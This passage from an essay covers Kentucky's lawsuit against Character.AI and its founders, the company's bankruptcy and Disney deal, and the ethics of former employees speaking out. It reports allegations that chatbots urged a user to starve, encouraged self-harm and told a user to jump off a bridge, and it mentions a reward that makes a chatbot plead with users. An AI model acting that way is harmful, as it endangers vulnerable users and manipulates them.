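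The releases in the Disney deal wouldn't protect employees from claims by injured users either, because the users never signed them. The founders had left two years before the deal, so releases for the staff Disney hired presumably don't cover them.

### Kentucky's case against the company and its founders

Kentucky sued Character Technologies, Shazeer and De Freitas in January 2026 under its consumer protection law. The central accusation from a wider coalition of states, which includes Kentucky, is that the company marketed the app as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) quotes this from the states' court notice. No court has ruled on the allegation.

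In October the state made public some passages it had blacked out. They describe conversations from 2025 in which chatbots allegedly urged a user worried about their weight to starve and encouraged another who was thinking about self-harm. Oberoi (2026) described the passages in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, relying on a Reuters report. The complaint does not give these users' ages, though it says some were children.

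The most useful passage for proving knowledge describes a March 2025 email in which a user complained to the company's help center about a chatbot's abusive replies. One reply allegedly told the user to jump off a bridge. If the email is genuine, the company had a specific warning in its files. One email doesn't show that senior managers knew of a pattern, so Kentucky would want to find out who read the email, how many similar ones arrived and what the company did next.

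The email is weak evidence against the founders, who had left seven months earlier. Kentucky needs evidence of what they decided before August 2024 about how the characters behaved, whom the app was for and what the company told parents. Shazeer's remark about launching "as fast as we can" would be relevant, as would any internal warning that reached him. The founders could argue, as they did in Florida, that the court has no power over them because they live elsewhere.

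The company has publicly responded by pointing to its safety measures. It ended open-ended chats for under-18s in late 2025 and called its changes "extraordinary steps" in a statement that Giella quotes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. It has also added tools for users in crisis. Oberoi could not reproduce the alleged behavior in October 2026. The changes may reduce future harm, but they don't show what the company knew in March 2025.

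The bankruptcy makes the founders more important to the case. A state can usually keep enforcing its consumer protection law against a bankrupt company, but it has to collect any money through the bankruptcy court. Kentucky seeks $2,000 for each willful violation, so 10,000 violations would cost $20 million, as much as Disney is paying for its license. The startup could not pay that and its other creditors in full. Shazeer and De Freitas are not bankrupt, and the pause on lawsuits against the startup does not usually cover them.

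### What people still owe after they leave

Most people who worked on a harmful product will never be sued, but some will still wonder whether they should do something. Professional codes give them limited guidance. Under the Association for Computing Machinery's 2018 code, computing professionals must report signs of risk that might result in harm, and whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders don't act. The code doesn't specify whether this duty ends with the job. Under the National Society of Professional Engineers' code, engineers must notify their employer and any other appropriate authority when someone overrules their judgment and endangers life. That code mentions former employers when it forbids engineers to disclose confidential information.

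Philosophers have given two main accounts of when someone must speak out. Richard De George, writing about the Ford Pinto in 1981, based the duty on preventing harm. He thought an engineer must go public only if the danger is serious, managers have failed to respond, the engineer has evidence that would convince an impartial person, and speaking out is likely to work. On this view, a former tester's duty weakens quickly, because their evidence is in the old employer's files and after a year they may not know whether the company has fixed the chatbot.

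Michael Davis objected in 1996 that whistleblowers often come too late to prevent anything. He argued that the duty to speak out comes from complicity, so people have it when their own work would otherwise contribute to a serious wrong. Davis was writing about current members of an organization, but his reasoning applies to some former members too. A researcher who designed the reward that makes a chatbot plead with users is still contributing to the harm as long as the company uses it. A tester who argued against the launch has contributed much less, so by Davis's argument they have little duty to speak out.

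Roger Boisjoly did more than either account clearly required. He was an engineer at Morton Thiokol who argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, but his managers overruled him. After the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven, he gave investigators his memos. He later left the company and spent years lecturing on engineering ethics. It would be unfair to expect everyone who has given a warning to lecture about it. Answering an investigator truthfully seems like a fair minimum, since it is less of a burden and nobody else may be able to explain what the person wrote.

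Someone who ignored a warning has a greater responsibility. In the invented case of the companion chatbot, the head of product read the tester's memo, launched anyway and later left. A lawyer will probably advise the head of product to say nothing, because an admission could be used in court. That advice is reasonable as far as the launch is concerned, but it is a poor excuse for leaving current users in danger. If another company has since bought the chatbot and its files, the memo is probably in an archive that nobody there has read. The head of product could tell the new owner where to find it in one email, which would be unlikely to breach any confidence because the company already has the memo.
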